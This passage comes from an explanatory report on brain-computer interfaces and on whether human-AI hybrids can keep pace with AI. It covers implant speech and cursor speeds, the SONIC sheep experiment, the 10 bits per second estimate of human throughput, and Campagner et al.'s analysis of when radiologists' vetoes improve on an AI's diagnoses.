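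The strongest evidence for speech comes from Harrell's use of a combined speech and cursor system at home. Nicholas Card and colleagues followed his near-daily use for almost two years, in a study that Nature Asia summarises. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute, nearly twice his speed in the 2024 study. He could rate each sentence and correct it with the cursor, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*.

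The system was less accurate in daily life than in the tests. Harrell's sentences averaged about eleven words, so if each word had independently had a 99% chance of being right, more than 99% of sentences would have had at most one wrong word. In practice, 92% were rated at least mostly correct. That is good enough for a man who would otherwise struggle to speak, but a healthy person would probably be annoyed by a keyboard that garbled one sentence in twelve.

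Two million words at 56 words per minute take about 600 hours, so he was producing words for less than a sixth of the 3,800 hours he used the system. He spent the rest on other things, such as moving the cursor, reading, listening and thinking. Doubling the decoder's speed would have saved him at most 300 hours in nearly two years.

Neuralink's claim of 75 words per minute is the fastest in the table and the least well documented. It comes from VOICE, a speech restoration trial that plans to enrol about six people, and the participant reached this speed in the first week of use. According to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Neuralink has not published a full peer-reviewed paper on the result or explained what the test task was or how stable the result is over time. The task matters because a person repeating sentences from a screen can go faster than one deciding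 what to say. Neuralink's list of updates includes a research abstract in the journal *Muscle & Nerve* on early data from the trial.

If the figure holds up, it is about half of 140 words per minute, which Neuralink gives as the speed of conversation and has set as its goal. Harrell's speed is 40% of that goal. For someone who can talk, speaking to an AI through a microphone is still faster than using any of these implants, and it needs no surgery.

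### Two hundred bits per second from sheep

Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, has reported a rate nearly twenty times the cursor record. Its test, SONIC, measures how much information an implant can pick up before anyone uses it to communicate. The preprint *SONIC* treats the brain and the implant together as a noisy communication channel. Researchers feed known information in through the senses and check how much they can recover from the electrodes.

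In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep with Paradromics' Connexus implant in the auditory cortex, the area that responds to sound. A decoder then predicted which tone had just played, using spike counts and signal strength from 421 channels in five-millisecond slices between 10 and 60 milliseconds after each tone began. They report an average of 201.9 bits per second for one sheep and 230.1 for another.

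The rate peaked with tones about ten milliseconds long. A hundred such tones fit into a second if there are no gaps between them, so 200 bits per second is about two bits per tone, enough to tell four equally likely notes apart without error.

In SONIC, the information came from a loudspeaker, and the researchers chose its pace and content, including frequencies that suited the neurons near each sheep's electrodes. A person who wants to say something has to decide what to say and then attempt the movements that express it, and SONIC includes neither step. The 200 bits per second therefore measures what the hardware can carry under favourable conditions, and it is not directly comparable with Harrell's speech.

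If electrodes can recover 200 bits per second from one part of the cortex, poor electrodes may not be what limits people controlling a cursor with brain signals to 11 bits per second. The limit could instead come from the decoder, the choice of brain area, or the person. Some neuroscientists estimate that people act at only about 10 bits per second by any means, which would suggest that the limit is the person.

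Spare capacity can also allow a quicker response. A decoder that waits longer collects more evidence and makes fewer errors, but long pauses disrupt conversation. SONIC's rate of over 200 bits per second came with a delay of 56 milliseconds, most of it used to gather context. The rate was still above 100 with a delay of only 11 milliseconds. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* argues that delay partly explains why trials report similar numbers of words per minute from devices with very different capacities. The point is sound, though the company has a commercial reason to stress it, and a recorded demonstration can easily hide a delay.

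Paradromics has started testing its Connexus implant in people. Surgeons at University of Michigan Health placed the first one in a woman who struggles to speak because of motor neuron disease, according to Neuroscience News' *Clinical Trial Tests Fully Implantable BCI for Advanced ALS*. The trial mainly tests safety, and speech performance is among its secondary measures. If hardware was the bottleneck in earlier speech systems, participants should clearly exceed 56 or 75 words per minute.

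### Musk's forecast and the measured trend

On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted on X that the output bandwidth of Telepathy, Neuralink's first product, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as quoted in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*. Tesla Mag notes that Neuralink has published no date or figure for the forecast.

Musk has made similar predictions before. In 2023 he described a long-term goal of increasing the bandwidth between people, or between people and machines, at least 1,000-fold. In August 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he imagined people communicating 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster than normal. That month he also expected Neuralink to exceed the world record by "orders of magnitude in the years to come", according to Popular Science. Two years later, the company's best result was about three times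 the best result from 2017, or about half an order of magnitude higher.

Cursor control rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in 2026, doubling about every five and a half years. As a rough projection, it would reach the 40 bits per second of ordinary speech in about ten years at that pace. The projection for speech decoders is similar. Stanford's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes the speed reached in 2023, and Neuralink's 75 words per minute in 2026 is about 21% higher. At that rate of growth, reaching 140 words per minute would take almost another ten years.

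Neither projection is very reliable. Each is based on two points, from different people doing different tasks, and the speech projection leaves out the fall in errors from about 24% to 5.8%, which was probably a greater achievement than the increase in speed. Most of the money and participants are also recent. Neuralink implanted its first participant in January 2024 and raised $650 million in 2025. An optimist could fairly expect faster progress in the next few years than in the last nine. But matching ordinary conversation would still fall well short of Musk's forecast, which is to beat the fastest talkers by a wide margin, and a fast talker exceeds 200 words per minute.

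Neuralink plans to transmit information faster by going from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, but tripling the number may not come close to tripling the speed. In the sheep, the information rate rose with the number of channels, but results in people have followed the electrode count less closely. In the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, threads pulled back from the brain and left only 10 to 15% of the electrodes working, or between 100 and 150 of them. Arbaugh could still control a cursor well, and Musk claimed he had doubled the world record, though Popular Science found it unclear which record Musk meant.

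The systems in the table all decode attempted or imagined movements of the hand, fingers or mouth. Better decoding can bring a paralysed person's output up to the speed at which they can attempt to speak, but to go far beyond that, a device would have to read something the person can produce faster than words. Lee Miller, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, told MIT Technology Review that it was "folly" to expect two people joined by wires to do better than they do by talking.

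In a more hopeful example from the same article, a mugging victim may picture the attacker's face clearly but need a long time to describe it to a sketch artist at 40 bits per second. An implant that could read the picture directly would help a great deal, and it might help an engineer with a half-formed design just as much. However, none of the trials above reads mental pictures, and progress in decoding attempted speech doesn't show that anyone will do so soon.

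### Electrodes, trials and approval

An implant also has to keep working for years in a living brain. In Neuralink's second participant, about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes (39%) worked, far better than in Arbaugh. The company says the fixes it made after Arbaugh's threads retracted improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious side effects linked to the device. It still wants to improve how well the threads stay in place over time. In June 2026 it reported its first operation in which the threads went through the dura, the brain's tough outer covering, without surgeons having to open it. That should make surgery less invasive, but it doesn't directly affect speed.

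Neuralink had implanted its device in three people by the end of 2024, 21 by January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start LINK, a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind meant to produce the evidence for approval. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that the FDA's permission is not approval of the implant, and that even a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval. In its announcement, Neuralink didn't give the number of participants or the trial's length.

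All of this work is for patients. LINK is open to people with ALS, and Neuralink's other studies recruit people who have lost the use of their limbs or their speech. A regulator can accept the risk of brain surgery for someone whose alternative is spelling out words with their eyes. A healthy person who wants to talk to an AI faster has much less to gain, so approval for that use would probably require separate trials. Even if a much faster implant appeared within a few years, it would reach patients first, and most of the people who might form hybrids with AI would still be typing or talking.

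## Getting information into the brain, and whether the brain is the limit

Someone working with an AI also has to take in what it produces. An implant might help with that too, if it could put sights, facts or skills into the brain faster than the eyes and ears do. But a faster connection in either direction helps little if the brain can't keep up with it.

### How stimulation produces a sensation

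The electrodes that record a neuron's spikes can also trigger them. A short pulse of current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, and if the change is large enough, they fire. Those spikes travel through the brain much as if they had begun in the eye or the skin, so what the person perceives depends mostly on where the electrode is. In the visual cortex, a pulse usually produces a phosphene, a small spot of light that seems to float in front of the person. In the area that receives signals from the hand, it can feel like pressure or tingling in one finger.

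The result is crude because each electrode excites a clump of neurons at once. In ordinary sight or touch, neighbouring neurons respond to different things and fire at different moments. To show someone the letter L, engineers have to find several electrodes whose phosphenes form that shape.

### What stimulation has done for people

In 2021 Eduardo Fernández's team in Spain reported on a completely blind 57-year-old woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. When the team stimulated several electrodes together, she could identify some letters and see the edges of objects. That is remarkable for someone without sight, but even if every electrode produced a separate spot, the image would have only 96 dots.

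For decades, researchers have worked on eye implants for forms of blindness in which the light-sensitive cells of the retina die but the nerve cells behind them survive. Electrodes placed in the eye stimulate the surviving cells with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, judge this approach unsuccessful. They report that all the patients remain legally blind and that the major companies have gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. They suggest having a computer describe the scene aloud instead.

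In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, the implant company behind the sheep experiment, partly agrees. He accepts that spoken descriptions are probably more useful to a blind person than 100 tiny flashes of light, but argues that such descriptions will be little consolation to people who want to see again. He also hopes that engineers can find areas deeper in the processing chain where less data would produce a richer experience.

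Results for touch have been better. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues in which a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. He also had 64 electrodes in the touch area of his brain, and the researchers used some of them to let him feel when the robotic hand made contact. With this feedback, his median time on a standard test of handling objects fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, mostly because he spent less time trying to grasp the objects. The effect is large, but it was measured in one person, and it restores a sense that able-bodied people already have.

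Memory devices come closest to improving thought. In 2018 Robert Hampson's team in North Carolina worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form new memories. They recorded how each patient's neurons fired during a picture-memory task and modelled the patterns that went with correct answers. They then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns while the patient looked at new pictures. Scores rose by about 37% over baseline in a short-term test and 35% in a longer-term one. The stimulation only helped patients remember what they had seen, so they still had to look at every picture.

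### Reading from a screen

A healthy person can get information from a computer by looking at it. Zheng and Meister note that a reader's eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 characters per second. At one bit per character, that is 28 to 45 bits per second, compared with about 13 for listening to spoken English. A 300-page report of 600,000 characters would therefore take roughly four to six hours to read. Speed readers read about 60 characters per second but understand less.

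The eye can send the brain far more information than reading requires. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which can fire around 50 times a second under strong stimulation, and each spike carries about two bits, so the nerve's capacity is up to 100 million bits per second. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a lower figure for the retina, nearly 10 million bits per second, but even that is more than 200,000 times what a fast reader gets from the page. An implant that only delivered text faster would add capacity to the one part of the path that already has capacity to spare.

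### Why nobody can load knowledge like a file

According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought that downloading information from one brain to another was infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Computers can copy files to each other because they use the same format. But one person may learn about inflation from a textbook and another from running a shop. If engineers recorded the pattern of activity in the shopkeeper's brain and reproduced it in the student's, it would activate neurons that had learned to do something else.

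In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a screen already puts words into the brain, and that the slow part is connecting them with what the reader believes and knows how to do. An implant would have to make those connections to beat reading, which would require decoding the "data format" of thought. They think scientists are still far from doing that.

Physical skills pose a further problem because they aren't stored in the brain alone. In Jiang's example, a pianist's cortical activity suits the size of her hands, the strength of her muscles, her hearing and the way she corrects mistakes, so transferring it to another player would work only if all of these matched. Cyclists likewise learn by wobbling, feeling the wobble and correcting it, until brain, body and bicycle settle into a stable pattern. Jiang thinks stimulation could improve the feedback and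 so speed up this learning, but could not replace it.

These arguments show that there is no common format, but not that translation is impossible. Speech decoders already learn each user's neural code from examples, and Hampson's team built a separate model for each patient. In principle, engineers might do the same for ideas. But a speech decoder only has to learn how one person attempts a few dozen sounds, while a system that wrote knowledge into the brain would have to learn how that person represents thousands of concepts and then change the connections between neurons so that the knowledge lasted. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether facts and abstract concepts could ever be written into the brain this way.

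Purely artificial systems don't need to get information into a brain. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with a copy of its weights and suitable hardware can run it with everything it has learned. The machine part of a hybrid can gain new knowledge in the same way, but the person still has to study.

### How Zheng and Meister get to ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the tightest limit on the flow of information is in the brain itself. They estimate that people turn information into behaviour at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing.

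To measure this, they ask how uncertain an observer would be about what a person will do next. If the possible actions are a₁, a₂ and so on, with probabilities p(a₁), p(a₂) and so on, the uncertainty is the entropy

H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)

That total includes twitches and yawns, which have nothing to do with the task. So they subtract whatever uncertainty would remain if the observer knew the task and everything that had happened so far, which they call the context C:

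I = H(A) − H(A|C)

When someone performs a task perfectly, the second term is zero because the task fully determines the right action. Dividing I by the time taken gives the rate in bits per second.

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten page. An advanced typist manages 120 words per minute, or two words per second. With five characters to a word and about one bit of information per character of English, the rate is

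2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when typing random letters. Explaining the figure another way, Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and that choosing one takes about ten bits.

To check whether finger speed is the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube, then puts on a blindfold and turns it from memory, so the two stages can be timed separately. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, with very little movement. The results for other activities are similar.

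| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
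| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

So "10 bits per second" is a rough centre for figures that differ by a factor of ten. The figures for games are especially rough. Zheng and Meister list StarCraft at 10, but elsewhere they count one bit for each of a champion's 1,000 actions per minute, which gives 16.7 bits per second. For Tetris, they describe up to 36 placements per piece and three or four pieces per second. If every placement is equally likely, that gives 16 to 21 bits per second, well above the 7 they report. They say the speech figure is too high because it includes much of the redundancy in language.

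Limits on getting information into the brain matter little compared with how little of it people use. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has six million cones, so an eye takes in about 1.6 billion bits per second. People use roughly one part in 100 million of what reaches their senses. Even a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would accumulate less than four gigabytes.

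Zheng and Meister don't know why the rate is so low. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, and the cortex has billions of neurons. Part of the explanation is that the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although following many lines at once would be a huge advantage. But nobody has found the part of the brain that forces people to think about one thing at a time.

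*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the limit lower still. It estimates that cognitive control, the process that selects which information gets priority, has a capacity of about 3 to 4 bits per second. The estimate is based on how accurately participants answered when the experimenters varied the uncertainty of the stimuli and how long they were shown.

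### Objections to the figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate" (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2024). But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. A hybrid needs the person for judgement and ideas, not for balance, so his objection doesn't affect the relevant part of the estimate.

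Angle's calculation about posture goes further. He counts 14 major joint groups, gives each only ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This is far more than 10, and it is conservative in that joints have many more than ten positions. But it treats the joints as independent and every snapshot as a new choice. An elbow that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent, and a person walking moves both legs in a regular pattern. The 465 bits describe the number of poses a body might take rather than how much a person decides each second.

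Paradromics has used the figure of 465 bits for two different arguments. Angle largely accepts that behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second and concludes that the body could do more than the mind directs it to do. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* uses the same figure to argue that people with a limit of 10 bits per second couldn't manage everyday movement. That doesn't follow if lower-level systems fill in the details. Jiang describes a skilled cube solver who makes only a few high-level choices per second, such as which face to turn. The spinal cord, the cerebellum, practised habits, touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest.

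Angle argues more convincingly that, when recording from the brain, a decoder may need a great many electrodes to recover a few bits of intention from noisy activity, just as a speed camera has to photograph a whole car in high resolution to capture the few characters on its number plate. This is a good reason to build high-capacity implants, but the extra capacity doesn't give a person more information to send.

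His other complaint is that people care about experience as well as results. In his imaginary carnival game, a player throws a basketball left if the screen shows a cat and right if it shows a dog. A computer could announce "cat", the player could answer "left", and a robot could throw the ball. The same one bit would get through, but the game would no longer be fun. This may be the strongest argument for giving a paralysed person a rich interface, but only the information transmitted matters when comparing routes to general capability.

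### What a low output rate says about thinking

A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 legal moves produces five bits in 600 seconds, or less than 0.01 bits per second, even if she thinks hard the whole time. A chess program that examines millions of positions before choosing the same move also produces five bits. The output rate therefore can't measure how much work went into a choice, or how good the choice was, for a person or a machine.

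A low output rate also doesn't prove that every stage inside the head is slow. Jiang notes that the existing measurements come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the hands or mouth. It is not known how large that stream might be. Most people feel that they have one, but Zheng and Meister regard this feeling as an illusion that arises because we could think any of a thousand things in the next second, which makes it seem as if we could think all of them at once.

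The cube and card records are evidence against a much faster stream, since competitors hardly move during inspection and their rates are still 12 to 18 bits per second. But these records measure memorising, and a mathematician looking for a proof may be doing something rather different. The claim that a person forms deliberate choices slowly is therefore safer than the claim that a person thinks at 10 bits per second.

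This difference matters less for an implant than it might seem. A decoder that reads deeper into the brain will pick up words the person considered and rejected, movements they planned and cancelled, and moods they didn't intend to share. Jiang argues that these count as the person's contribution only after the person selects and confirms them, which may be slow. Reading more of the brain could help the decoder predict what someone wants to say, saving them some effort, but it would also produce more material for them to approve.

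Jiang adds an evolutionary reason to doubt that engineers could speed up the inner stream. Across mammals, brain volume has grown several thousandfold, yet the brain's rhythms have kept similar frequencies, possibly because they must stay in step with muscles, whose basic proteins have changed little. A brain that formed intentions a hundred times faster would be working at speeds its ancestors never needed. This argument is speculative, but Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, also told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the speed limit.

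### Bostrom's whole brain prosthesis

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a faster connection would not make people much more intelligent. He first pointed to the risks of implants, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. He thought healthy people would have little reason to accept such risks, because a computer outside the head already provides most of what an implant might offer, such as perfect recall and fast arithmetic.

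His central claim is that getting more data into the brain would do little to increase the rate at which people think and learn unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that makes sense of it. That machinery includes almost all of the brain, so they would need what he called a "whole brain prosthesis". But a device that could do the work of a whole brain would be a general AI, which would not need to be implanted in a person.

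The reading figures support the first half of his claim. If people use only a few dozen of the millions of bits per second that reach the brain from the eye, they are not short of input. "Almost all of the brain" is more open to challenge. Engineers might learn to replace or assist some functions long before others, and Hampson's device already assists one. During that time, a person with a partial prosthesis could do things that neither an ordinary person nor a machine could do.

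Partial upgrades have two drawbacks, however. The first is that if a machine can do a job inside the head, it can often do it outside, as a calculator does, without surgery. The exceptions are functions so closely mixed with thinking that a person can't easily hand them over, and memory may be one. The second is that the remaining functions still run at their old speed. If storing and recalling facts takes a fifth of the time someone spends on a problem, a perfect memory device saves at most that fifth.

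Bostrom's argument therefore works best against removing the brain's limit altogether, since the AI would already exist by then. It doesn't rule out that a person who still has that limit could help a machine. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and a slow human adviser may still be useful to a machine that has not yet reached general capability.

### Musk's case for merging

Musk's argument starts with the brain's output. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". He described the problem as one of bandwidth: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." When he announced Telepathy in January 2024, he set the goal of letting someone like Stephen Hawking communicate faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer (Fortune, 2024).

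This can be read as a reply to Bostrom in which nobody has to think faster or absorb more data. People would supply the intentions, machines would do the rest, and a fast enough link would keep the machines' actions in line with those intentions. The worry is that a machine running a million times faster than a person will have moved on before she finishes typing an objection.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through a bundle of electrodes and could just as well use a telephone. Their estimate may be too low, since their own table lists speaking and reading as several times faster. But even at 40 bits per second, the link would be no faster than talking.

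Angle concedes much of this, even though his company sells bandwidth. He writes that if the only concern is completing tasks, today's implants already carry enough data for people to leave their bodies behind and direct robots through a chat window. His case for more bandwidth depends on the experience of seeing, moving and being in control.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the worry about intent into a formula. Kitamura writes Φ for the brain's own capacity and F for the information that has to flow between brain and machine. The amount of decision-making that is still authentically the person's is g(Φ, F), where g rises with both. Because the brain has to handle the flow, F can't exceed Φ, and so

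g(Φ, F) ≤ g(Φ, Φ)

The right-hand side stays the same however powerful the machine becomes, so the person can authorise only a limited amount of its processing. This result assumes that whatever makes consent valid must happen in the brain, so it is not evidence about real implants. But it shows a limit to Musk's proposal, because a better link raises F only until F reaches Φ.

### Steering an agent with a few bits

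On 30 October 2026, Neuralink showed a man with ALS in the VOICE speech trial using a brain implant to give commands to Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. According to Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026), he imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a command, and a Grok agent then carried out the task on a computer by itself. An agent is an AI that takes a series of actions, such as opening programs and clicking buttons, to reach a goal.

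The engineers built and tested the prototype with him during a 72-hour session at his home. He had needed a button to start and stop decoding, and they replaced it with software that detects when he is trying to speak. They also fed his synthetic voice into iPhone calls so that he could call his wife. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) points out that Neuralink tested the new functions with only one participant and hasn't published detailed figures on their speed, accuracy or reliability.

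The implant makes an enormous difference for him because he can't speak or type. To see what it would add for someone who can, consider the command "Compare these three contracts and list the clauses that conflict". These ten words carry about 50 bits at one bit per character. Suppose the agent needs ten minutes to do the work.

| How the person gives the command | Time to give it | Total time |
|---|---|---|
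| Typing at 50 words per minute | 12 seconds | 10 min 12 s |
| An implant at 75 words per minute | 8 seconds | 10 min 8 s |
| Speaking at 140 words per minute | about 4 seconds | 10 min 4 s |
| An imagined implant at 750 words per minute | under 1 second | 10 min 1 s |
| Typing at 50 words per minute, with an agent twice as fast | 12 seconds | 5 min 12 s |

An implant ten times as fast as today's best saves seven seconds, while doubling the agent's speed saves five minutes, even for someone using a keyboard. The 50 bits are enough because the agent supplies nearly everything else: how to open the files, what a clause is, and what makes two clauses conflict. A better agent would do more with the same 50 bits, whether they came from electrodes or a microphone.

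An AI agent also needs fewer bits from the user as it learns their preferences. If someone chooses between two options and the agent has no idea which they will prefer, the choice carries one bit. If the agent can predict the choice with 99% accuracy, it carries only about 0.08 bits on average. Progress in AI therefore reduces the need for a fast link, whereas Musk's argument suggests it would increase that need.

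This saving can make it unclear how much of a message is the person's own. In 2025 Brad Smith, another Neuralink user, had Grok help write his replies on X. Futurism reported concerns that this blurred the line between what he meant to say and what Grok suggested. When a person uses a few bits to select a long answer, most of the answer comes from the machine, and even the person may find it hard to say whether they would have put it that way.

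By the definitions used here, the Grok demonstration is also less of a hybrid than it looks. The man chose the task, but the agent then worked alone, much as Gelernter's geometry program did. The pair becomes a hybrid again if he watches the agent and corrects it as it works.

A person who guides an AI agent through a brain implant still has to read about what the agent is doing. Suppose the agent pauses before each important step and shows him a 200-character summary to approve or reject. At ordinary reading speed, he needs four to seven seconds to read it, plus time to decide. Faster output from the brain could shorten only the time he takes to send his answer, which is already a fraction of a second. To guide the agent more closely, he has to read and judge more of its work, and an implant that transmits his decisions doesn't make him read or judge faster.

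## How a human judgement and a machine judgement combine

A person who can veto an AI's answers improves the results only if most of the answers they veto are wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) makes this condition precise for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has a fracture, and checks it against seven sets of clinical decisions.

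### Eight patterns

In this set-up the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Three digits label each pattern, in the order person, AI, final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept the right answer. Here are the counts from two of the datasets.

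| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | only the AI right, final decision wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | only the AI right, final decision right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | only the person right, final decision wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | only the person right, final decision right | 202 | 954 |
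| 110 | both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | both right, final decision right | 947 | 6,464 |
| | Total | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Campagner and colleagues define three properties that a team may or may not have. Agreement means that whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, it becomes the final decision, so patterns 001 and 110 never occur. Human correction means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right:

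Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Algorithmic correction is the mirror image. When the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right:

Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Their Theorem 1 connects these to synergy, the case where the team beats both of its members. If agreement holds, then

synergy ⇔ human correction and algorithmic correction

Proposition 2 covers the case that matters most as AI improves. If agreement holds and the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, then

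synergy ⇔ human correction

One condition is enough here because a team that beats the AI has automatically beaten the weaker person as well.

The proof is short. The team and the AI both score a point in patterns 011 and 111, so those cancel when we subtract one accuracy from the other:

Pr(final decision right) − Pr(AI right) = [Pr(101) − Pr(010)] + [Pr(001) − Pr(110)]

When the person and the AI agree, the second bracket is zero. The remainder is the share of cases in which the person corrected the AI's mistake, minus the share in which the person rejected the AI's right answer. This is close to bookkeeping, and it provides no way to recognise the AI's mistakes. But it shows that only the disagreements matter, and that these two shares are enough to answer the question.

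### How much room the person has

The person can't rescue more cases than there are cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. With agreement, therefore,

gain over the AI ≤ Pr(person right, AI wrong) ≤ 1 − Pr(AI right)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, an ideal partner can add at most 20 percentage points. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is one point. Real partners can add less, because they also get wrong some of the cases the AI gets wrong. A person who is right 76% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, could add at most about 15 points in the first case and 0.8 points in the second.

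| AI's accuracy | Largest possible gain over the AI |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15.2 points |
| 90% | 7.6 |
| 95% | 3.8 |
| 99% | 0.8 |

As an AI improves, the room for a person to add to its accuracy can stay the same for a while if the person's strengths increasingly match the AI's remaining weaknesses. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and a person can solve half of the cases it gets wrong, the room is ten percentage points. If the AI then rises to 90%, the room stays at ten points only if the person can solve every case the AI still gets wrong. Above 90%, the room must fall below ten points because the AI gets fewer than 10% of cases wrong.

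A gain of less than a percentage point can still remove a large share of a system's errors. A person who raises a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.5% has halved its errors, which would matter a great deal in aviation or intensive care.

### What happened with the knee scans

In the knee study, 12 radiologists in Italy read MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI, whose answers researchers had prepared. The AI was right in 80% of the 1,548 decisions, the radiologists alone in 76%, and the radiologists with the AI's advice in 77%. The combination showed slight augmentation, because it did better than the radiologists alone, but no synergy, because it did worse than the AI alone.

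In 223 cases (14%) only the radiologist was right, so an arbiter who always picked the right answer when either party had it would have beaten the AI, scoring 95%. Instead, the team got 46 fewer cases right than the AI alone. The radiologists corrected the AI in 202 cases but wrongly overruled it in 238, a net loss of 36. They lost a net ten more by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed.

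The radiologists deferred to the AI too little, not too much. The AI was right and the radiologist wrong in 284 cases, and in 238 of those (84%) the radiologist kept the wrong answer. If the radiologists had accepted the AI's answer in 47 of those 238 cases, the team would have beaten the AI.

### Three successes in seven

Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the share of cases in which only the person was right and how often the AI was wrong when the person overruled it. Human correction requires the last figure to be above 50%.

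| Task | Person | AI | Together | Only the person right | AI wrong when overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 14% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 10% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 17% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 9% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 9% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 15% | 59% |
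| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 14% | 79% |

Synergy, in bold, appeared in all three datasets where the person was more accurate than the AI and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Seven datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the inflammation study fell short of synergy by only 21 decisions out of 4,480. The pattern is still discouraging for a hybrid that is supposed to keep its lead as AI improves.

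The gain on X-rays is the largest but the least certain. It comes from 288 decisions, and agreement failed in 26 of them, where the final decision went against an answer that the orthopaedist and the AI shared. Sixteen of those shared answers were right. To cover such cases, Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version, Theorem 4. It uses the net loss from abandoning shared answers, Pr(110) − Pr(001), which is the share of right answers lost that way minus the share of wrong ones put right. Synergy occurs exactly when the person's net corrections, Pr(101) − Pr(010), and the AI's, Pr(011) − Pr(100), are both larger than this net loss. On the X-rays, the net corrections were 36 cases for the person and 33 for the AI, and the net loss was 6.

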